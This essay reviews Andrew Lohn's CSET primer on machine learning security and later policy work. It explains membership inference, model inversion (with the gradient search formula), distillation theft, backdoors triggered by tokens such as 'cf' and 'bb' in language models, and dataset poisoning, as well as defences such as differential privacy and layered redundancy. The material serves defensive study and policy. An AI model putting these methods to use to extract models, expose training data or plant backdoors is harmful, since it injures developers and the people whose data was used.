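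The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April without opposition. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, estimated that it would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. The bill then seems to have stalled. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. It will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. A separate bipartisan bill, which Johnson (2026) described in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, would have NIST write guidance on these attacks. The government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

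Critics object that H.R. 8283 relies too heavily on terms of service to define extraction. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) explains that these are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list, since the accusations may otherwise rest on what AI companies choose to disclose.

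### Membership inference

A model can also reveal facts about the people whose data it was trained on. Lohn imagines a company that offers a medical diagnosis after customers answer questions about their symptoms. The company could delete its patient records after training, but the model would already have learned from them.

Membership inference exploits a model's overconfidence on its training records, where it tends to do better than on similar records it has never seen. In Lohn's example, John Doe's record was in the training data and Jane Doe's was not. The attacker enters each person's details and compares the model's confidence. If the model is 97% confident for John and 80% for Jane, despite their similar symptoms, John's record was probably in the training data.

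High confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data, because some records are easy to classify even for a model that never trained on them. In stronger attacks, the attacker therefore trains reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles.

Lohn writes that the attacker would "thereby learn his sensitive medical history", which goes too far as a general rule. To run the attack, the attacker needs to know most of John's record already, and learns only that it was in the training data. That can be very revealing if all the data came from patients at an HIV clinic, but much less so if it came from everyone in a large city.

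Lohn also expected membership inference to become harder as the training data grows, because one person among millions has little effect on any parameter. Later work on language models mostly supports this. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models with up to a billion parameters to run one of the strongest known attacks. Given a random training document and a random document from outside the training data, the attack ranked the training document higher more often than the 50% expected from guessing, but less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions. At that rate, an attacker could seldom be sure whether a particular document was in the training data, and would first have to train all those reference models.

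### Model inversion

Model inversion starts from one of the model's output categories. In a face recognition system, the inputs are pictures and the categories are people's names, so the attacker starts with a name and tries to recover that person's face.

Nobody can run the model backwards, so the attacker searches. Lohn compares the process to a police sketch artist who keeps correcting a drawing as a witness reacts to it. The attacker begins with a random image $x_0$ and repeatedly changes it to raise $p_{\text{name}}(x)$, the model's probability that $x$ shows the target:

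$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\nabla_x \ln p_{\text{name}}(x_t)$$

This resembles the attack on the photograph of Healy Hall, except that the attacker starts from noise and can change the image by any amount. An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters can search by trial and error, much as Tencent's researchers did with Tesla's rain detector.

A high score does not guarantee a recognisable face, because the search can easily end at a kind of adversarial example that scores highly but looks like noise to a person. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which Lohn cites, uses a second model, trained on public pictures, to keep the search among realistic faces. Even then, the result shows what the model associates with the name, which need not match any photograph in the training data. Lohn adds that attackers can invert other kinds of model, for example to infer someone's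 buying habits from a system that detects fraud.

### Differential privacy

Lohn was more hopeful about protecting training data than about any other defence. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what a trained model reveals. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record, and let $M$ be a training process that includes some randomness. The process is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

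$$P[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D')\in S]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures the possible loss of privacy (it is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ that limits changes to an image). When $\varepsilon$ is small, training is almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without John's record, so an attacker can learn little from the finished model about whether his record was used.

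The limit holds however clever the attacker is. Suppose that an observer starts with even odds on whether John's record was in the data. Seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which caps the observer's certainty at

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

That is 52.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73.1% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.3% for $\varepsilon = 5$, so calling a model "differentially private" means little without giving the value of $\varepsilon$.

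Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far any one record can move the parameters at each step of training and then adding random noise. The noise also blurs patterns the model should learn, especially rare ones. Lohn wrote in 2020 that the resulting loss of performance was the reason few developers used the technique.

Differential privacy still makes language models much less useful. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters and was then the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its $\varepsilon$ is at most 2, which corresponds to a cap of 88% on the accuracy of membership inference, with a tiny extra allowance for failure. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee covers one stretch of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) at a time, so it gives much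 weaker protection to a fact that appears in many documents.

Lohn points out that differential privacy does not hide what a group has in common. If most patients from one town have the same illness, a model will learn the connection with or without John's record. Anyone who knows that John lives there can then guess his diagnosis. Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction either, because the attacker wants to copy the general abilities that training is supposed to produce.

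### Limits on queries

Against extraction and inversion, Lohn suggests limiting how often customers can use a model or making its answers less accurate. If the bank rounds its model's probabilities to one decimal place, for example, the attacker receives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1, and calculates weights of 0.85 and −2.2 instead of the true 1 and −2. The attacker could reduce this error with more queries, and honest customers would get the rounded answers too. Limiting queries would hardly help here, because three were enough to extract the model.

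An attacker needs far more queries for a large model, but a company that charges for each use does not want to refuse queries. Attackers can also easily get around limits on each account by using many accounts. At its peak, by Anthropic's count, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 900 per account. A business that runs Claude in its own software could easily need more than that.

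Anthropic has instead tried to make each query less useful to a distiller. Its newer models accept protected reasoning only if it is sent back with the exact conversation that produced it, and otherwise return an error. Anthropic admits in *Preserved thinking* that this also affects legitimate developers, whose programs may shorten a long conversation or add tools partway through. They have to adapt their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning. On most of these models the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, but on the two newest it covers everyone.

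*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that the amount of reasoning data distillers were collecting fell by 90 to 99%. Distillers can still learn from summaries and answers. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a standard set of programming problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026).

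In the same report, Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text by which it charges. It now bills customers for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, which occasionally penalises customers who did nothing wrong. Distillers pay for access, so a company that lets them continue earns more in the short term, and those that Anthropic turns away can move to a competitor with weaker defences.

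## The four findings and CSET's later work on AI security

### Risks to accept or refuse

Lohn's first finding is that machine learning brings new vulnerabilities, and that officials must decide in each case whether to accept them. His examples range from a film recommendation system, which carries little risk because few people would gain from making it err, to national security systems, which have many well-funded enemies with strong reasons to attack. Other software has vulnerabilities too, so Lohn does not conclude that governments should avoid machine learning. He asks officials to learn which attacks are possible and how well the defences work before they decide.

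Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and the primer gives little help with them. It does not name an agency to make the decision, propose a budget or set a test that a model should pass. An official considering a model that schedules helicopter repairs, for instance, would better understand what could go wrong but would still have no procedure for deciding whether to use it.

Six months later, *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) was much more specific about one part of the problem, the ready-made components that developers share. When Google moved its Translate service to neural networks in 2016, its engineers could replace 500,000 lines of code with 500 because shared code provided the other functions. TensorFlow, one of the libraries Translate relies on, has 2.5 million lines. An attacker who tampers with a component like that can reach every product that uses it.

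Lohn describes three kinds of shared resource. One is datasets, such as ImageNet, which has more than 14 million hand-labelled images. Researchers have shown that they can poison such a dataset without mislabelling anything. In the "poison frogs" experiment, they made nearly invisible changes to pictures of frogs, and a model trained on them mistook planes for frogs.

Developers also download pretrained models and adapt them to new tasks. These models are even harder to check, because the publisher may not provide the training data, or may provide a clean dataset that differs from the one used in training. In one demonstration, a backdoor let unusual letter combinations such as "cf" and "bb" control whether a language model rated a review as positive or negative. The backdoor could survive retraining on new data.

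The third resource is code libraries, which can contain ordinary bugs. TensorFlow's security page listed two vulnerabilities from 2019 and 34 from 2020. Some libraries also shrink pictures in an unsafe way before a model receives them. Lohn shows a large photograph of Georgetown's campus that becomes a picture of a triceratops when a library reduces it to 299 by 299 pixels. Unlike his attack on the picture of Healy Hall, this one does not exploit the neural network, and defenders can easily stop it once they know to look for it.

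Several of the ten recommendations in *Poison in the Well* give a task to a particular body:

| Body | What Lohn proposes |
|---|---|
| Defense Department and intelligence agencies | List the datasets, models and libraries that critical systems use most |
| NIST | Develop guidelines for a repository of versions known to be safe |
| National Science Foundation or NIST | Track who produces and uses shared resources |
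| National Security Agency, Cyber Command, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Consider setting up AI "red teams", which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses |
| Congress | Consider grants to secure libraries, datasets and models |

Lohn also points to TrojAI, a competition run by the intelligence community's research agency and the only one he found for detecting sabotage in pretrained models. It covered only the simplest image models, and he wanted other agencies to copy and expand it. But he doesn't specify funding amounts, and none of the ten recommendations sets a security rule for private developers.

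Lohn presented several of these ideas to two U.S. House subcommittees on 11 May 2022. In his testimony, *Securing the Digital Commons* (Lohn, 2022), he asked for trusted copies of shared resources and funding for security audits, which attract few volunteers. He also wanted agencies to collect a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in each program the government buys or builds.

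### Short-lived defences and brittle attacks

When Lohn wrote in 2020 that new defences might help only briefly, he had seen researchers break one defence after another. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers. The entry needed additional training on more than a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attacks still worked more than half the time. Bunzel's figures show that defences have improved considerably since then, so this case is a poor guide to what developers can achieve now.

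Lohn and Hoffman's explanation has lasted better. A company that finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually correct a few lines of code and send every customer the same patch. A model's behaviour comes from its data, so there is rarely a faulty line to correct. Retraining may cost too much. OpenAI left a known bug in its language model GPT-3 because it did not consider the bug serious enough to justify retraining, at an estimated $4.6 million. A repair can also create a new weakness. A defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a picture may help them make one appear where there is none.

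Lohn and Hoffman therefore expected responsibility for security to shift from vendors to users. They compare vulnerable models to software that its maker no longer supports, such as the Windows XP systems that left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017. Users of such systems need to know about the risk, but the rules for reporting vulnerabilities focus on telling vendors. The British government did not disclose flaws in software that it considered "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw would not make the software secure. If governments applied that reasoning to machine learning, many users would never learn about the risks they had accepted. Telling them would only partly help, because a customer who cannot retrain a model can do little except stop using it or rely on it less.

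The same brief also weakens the primer's warning about attacks. Lohn and Hoffman say that attack code for machine learning is brittle, often fails, and has caused less disruption in the real world than laboratory results suggested. Researchers often assume that an attacker has the necessary access instead of showing how to get it. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a pattern painted on a missile launcher, which has to hide the launcher in every frame of a video.

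Lohn told a Senate subcommittee on 3 May 2022 that there were "few openly reported cases" of direct attacks on AI algorithms outside laboratories (*Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, Lohn, 2022). He added that he had no access to classified sources or private company data.

Musser, Spring and colleagues report in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had collected 15 case studies of attacks on AI systems by September 2022. Only one, the poisoning of the chatbot Tay, resembled a real-world attack of a type that researchers study. Another public database, which covers AI incidents in general, also contained only one clear case. Both counts are probably too low, because many security teams would not recognise an attack on a model and companies have little reason to publicise one. But the record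 gives little support to the claim by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, that such attacks were "already impacting commercial" systems.

These findings qualify Lohn's forecast more than his explanation of the technology. He was right that a researcher could fool a model with few resources, but he should have given more prominence to his caveat about reaching the victim. He also expected the attacks in the primer to become common. Distillation has become common, but by 2022 there was little public sign that attacks using altered pictures and stickers had.

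### Redundancy and the stop sign

Lohn's third finding is that developers who cannot make a model reliable can still prevent its errors from causing harm. His example is a sticker that makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The error is dangerous only if the car then drives into a busy junction. The car might still stop if it takes into account that junctions usually have stop signs, detects crossing traffic with a laser, or detects other cars stopping.

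Some invented numbers show how much this can help. Suppose that the sticker fools the sign reader 90% of the time, and that the car has two backups, each of which misses the danger 5% of the time. If the backups fail independently, the chance that everything fails is

$$0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.00225$$

or 0.225%, about two cars in every thousand. Now suppose that both backups depend on the same faulty component, so that whenever one misses the danger, the other does too. The chance becomes

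$$0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$$

or 4.5%, twenty times as high. The second backup has added nothing.

Lohn had studied this problem before he joined CSET. In *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), he considers $n$ layers of defence that each fail with probability $p$, and gives the chance that they all fail as

$$f^{\,n-1}p^{\,n}$$

The factor $f$ is 1 when the layers fail independently and larger when they tend to fail together. For the two backups above, a shared fault makes $f$ equal to 20. Lohn mentions in the primer that attackers may find a single point of failure, but doesn't explain how much of the benefit of redundancy it can remove. For example, a second camera would be a poor backup for the first because the same sticker could fool both. In a paper on machine learning in cybersecurity, CSET recommends diversity as well as redundancy.

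Human oversight, the other protection Lohn recommends, also works only if the person overseeing the system can take over. He later advised buyers to insist on manual controls and advised operators to keep up the skills to use them.

The advice seems to hold for AI agents, which are programs in which a model acts through other software. Lohn (2025) calls these agents "notoriously vulnerable and fallible" in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Advice on prompt injection from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre follows the same principle, since it relies on limits outside the model.

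A more serious challenge comes from attackers who learn. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025), Lohn models computer networks with many layers of defence. Suppose that there are ten layers and that each fails 43% of the time. An attacker who starts afresh with every attempt has to get through all ten at once, which takes on average

$$\frac{1}{p^{\,n}} = \frac{1}{0.43^{10}} \approx 4{,}600$$

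attempts. An attacker who remembers how to defeat each layer can break them one by one, and on average fails only

$$\frac{n(1-p)}{p} = \frac{10 \times 0.57}{0.43} \approx 13$$

times before all ten are broken.

Against this second attacker, the layers mainly give the defender time to notice the intrusion, remove the attacker and repair the damage. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that even one of them gets through undetected is below 5%. Doubling the number of layers, their strength or the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in a hundred million.

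In April 2026, Lohn cited this paper in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, but drew a gloomier conclusion. An attacker in China had combined about twenty AI models, using Anthropic's technology, to attack real organisations. The methods were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them. Lohn said layered defence "breaks down" against an AI adversary that keeps probing and learning where the holes are. His own model suggests this happens only if defenders are bad at detecting intruders. Detection is likely to be much harder in the stop-sign case, because an attacker could buy the same car and test stickers in private.

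### Restraint in attacking other countries' AI

Lohn's fourth finding is that attacking other countries' machine learning systems often does the United States more harm than good. He still lists considerable benefits. American forces could make an enemy weapon misidentify its targets or send autonomous vehicles off course, and spies could steal models and learn about their training data. The threat of such attacks might also discourage rivals from fielding dangerous AI weapons.

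On the other hand, Lohn argues that the United States is among the countries that stand to benefit most from AI, so it has the most to lose if attacks on AI become normal. By holding back from such attacks, it could set an example and establish that civilian systems and critical infrastructure are off limits. Restraint might also help the government win over AI specialists, whom national security officials were eager to recruit.

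Lohn weighs these considerations without estimating any of them, including what a successful attack would be worth and how many specialists would object to one. Having the most to lose is a good reason for the United States to defend its own systems, but it justifies restraint only if other countries respond with restraint of their own. Lohn admits that adversaries will make their own decisions and that norms alone will not solve the problem. In the body of the primer he writes only that restraint "may be a wise stance", which is weaker than the finding's headline.

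Lohn made a narrower and stronger case in *Poison in the Well*, which proposed international talks on the ethics of attacking shared resources, starting with datasets and models for autonomous driving. Many countries have an interest in protecting these because tampering with them would mainly endanger civilians. He also thought an agreed rule could help justify an aggressive response to anyone who broke it.

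*Poison in the Well* also identifies a more concrete drawback of attacking. American companies run most of the sites where developers share code and models, which makes those resources more likely to be trustworthy. If American aggression drove other countries away, they might build rival sites that the United States could not trust. China was already developing alternatives to GitHub, the largest American code-sharing site, after US sanctions had restricted access to it in some countries. This is an argument against sabotaging shared resources, but it has little bearing on attacks on an enemy's weapons in wartime.

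Later experience has not been encouraging for norms. In his 2026 testimony, Lohn recalled that when Barack Obama met Xi Jinping, people hoped China might stop using cyberespionage for commercial gain. He said he now heard less optimism about such restraint. He also said that leaked code from the American company Anthropic contained a routine intended to poison models built to copy the company's product.

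### From voluntary measures to mandatory standards

The 2023 report by Musser and colleagues came out of a workshop that CSET and Stanford University held in July 2022 for specialists from industry, government, law and research. Lohn helped organise it. Most participants thought that organisations should adapt existing cybersecurity procedures to handle weaknesses in AI instead of creating a separate system. They wanted companies to share information about attacks in confidence, and agencies to provide places where developers could test models, as the government already did for face recognition.

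Participants disagreed about keeping flaws secret. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the vendor has a patch. One participant argued that flaws without a patch should stay secret for longer, since publishing them helps attackers. Another argued that secrecy has little purpose if no patch is coming, and that users need the information to protect themselves. The second view is close to the one in *Securing AI*.

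The participants did not think it was time for comprehensive legislation on liability for vulnerable AI. They also advised against extending the main federal hacking law to attacks on models. That law often depends on whether someone gained unauthorised access to a computer, and an attacker who only sends a model a misleading input may not need such access. But they expected other laws to cover malicious attacks and feared that a new offence would be too broad.

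By 2025 CSET was also studying how AI would affect hacking in general. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. AI can find flaws faster and give unskilled attackers better tools, but it can also help defenders with the many routine tasks that already overwhelm them. Defenders need those tasks done reliably, because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. Attackers care less about errors and more about new ideas. Lohn therefore wants AI developers to get more recognition for reliability and less for novelty.

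Some of his advice extends the primer to this broader subject. He calls for security and reliability standards for AI in critical systems. He also warns against giving one model access to all of an organisation's secrets or controls, because such a model, though very useful, would be an exceptionally attractive target.

Others have since reported attacks of the kind Lohn expected. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The attacker got into devices with stolen credentials because the owners had used weak passwords and no second login check. In June an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were only months away, according to *AI could breach government and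 business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026). Two months earlier, Lohn had told the commission that it was still unclear who would benefit more.

In that testimony, he went well beyond the workshop's voluntary measures and called for mandatory cybersecurity standards for companies that develop advanced AI. He considered the state laws in California and New York too general and wanted more specific federal rules. To spare smaller companies, these rules could apply only above a threshold like those in California's law, which are based on computing spending or annual revenue of $500 million.

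If Congress could not pass such a law, Lohn suggested that CISA might be able to impose the rules itself, or at least require companies to report breaches. The Transportation Security Administration had already issued cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways under both the Biden and Trump administrations. But Lohn also described CISA as understaffed after layoffs and with uncertain leadership, so it is doubtful that the agency could handle a new duty.

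AI companies were asking for energy, water, financial backing and relief from regulation. As a further condition of this public support, Lohn wanted Congress to demand that they first prove they could protect their technology from China.

These rules would mostly protect AI companies from theft and intrusion. They would not prevent attacks that use a sticker to mislead a car's vision system, and buyers would still have to answer the primer's question of when a model is safe enough to use.

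Lohn also wanted to change how people report software flaws. People who find a flaw usually give the vendor 90 days' notice before publishing it. AI now finds so many flaws that software maintainers cannot keep up, so he suggested adjusting the notice period to the number of flaws and asking whoever finds them to write and test more of the patches.

### The primer's reception

The clearest references to the primer outside CSET are in the American defence press. In an article about a possible military contest over AI, National Defense Magazine named the primer and quoted its statement that machine learning systems are "rife with vulnerabilities". Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted it in September 2021, calling it a Georgetown paper without giving its title. That article reported a warning by Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, who had asked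 what the service was doing to defend its algorithms and training data. The magazine added the primer's points about patching and human oversight, but did not say that O'Brien had read it.

Lohn cited the primer in *Poison in the Well* but did not name it in his written statements to the Senate and House in May 2022. He also did not name it in another statement, to a House subcommittee under Representative Yvette Clarke, though he repeated its main message that AI systems need protections of their own. In his 2026 testimony, he cited his newer work instead.

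The Air & Space Forces article also says the primer argues for transparent AI, so that people can understand how a system reached its result. CSET repeats this in its notice of the article. In the primer, Lohn argues for redundancy and human oversight but does not ask for transparency.
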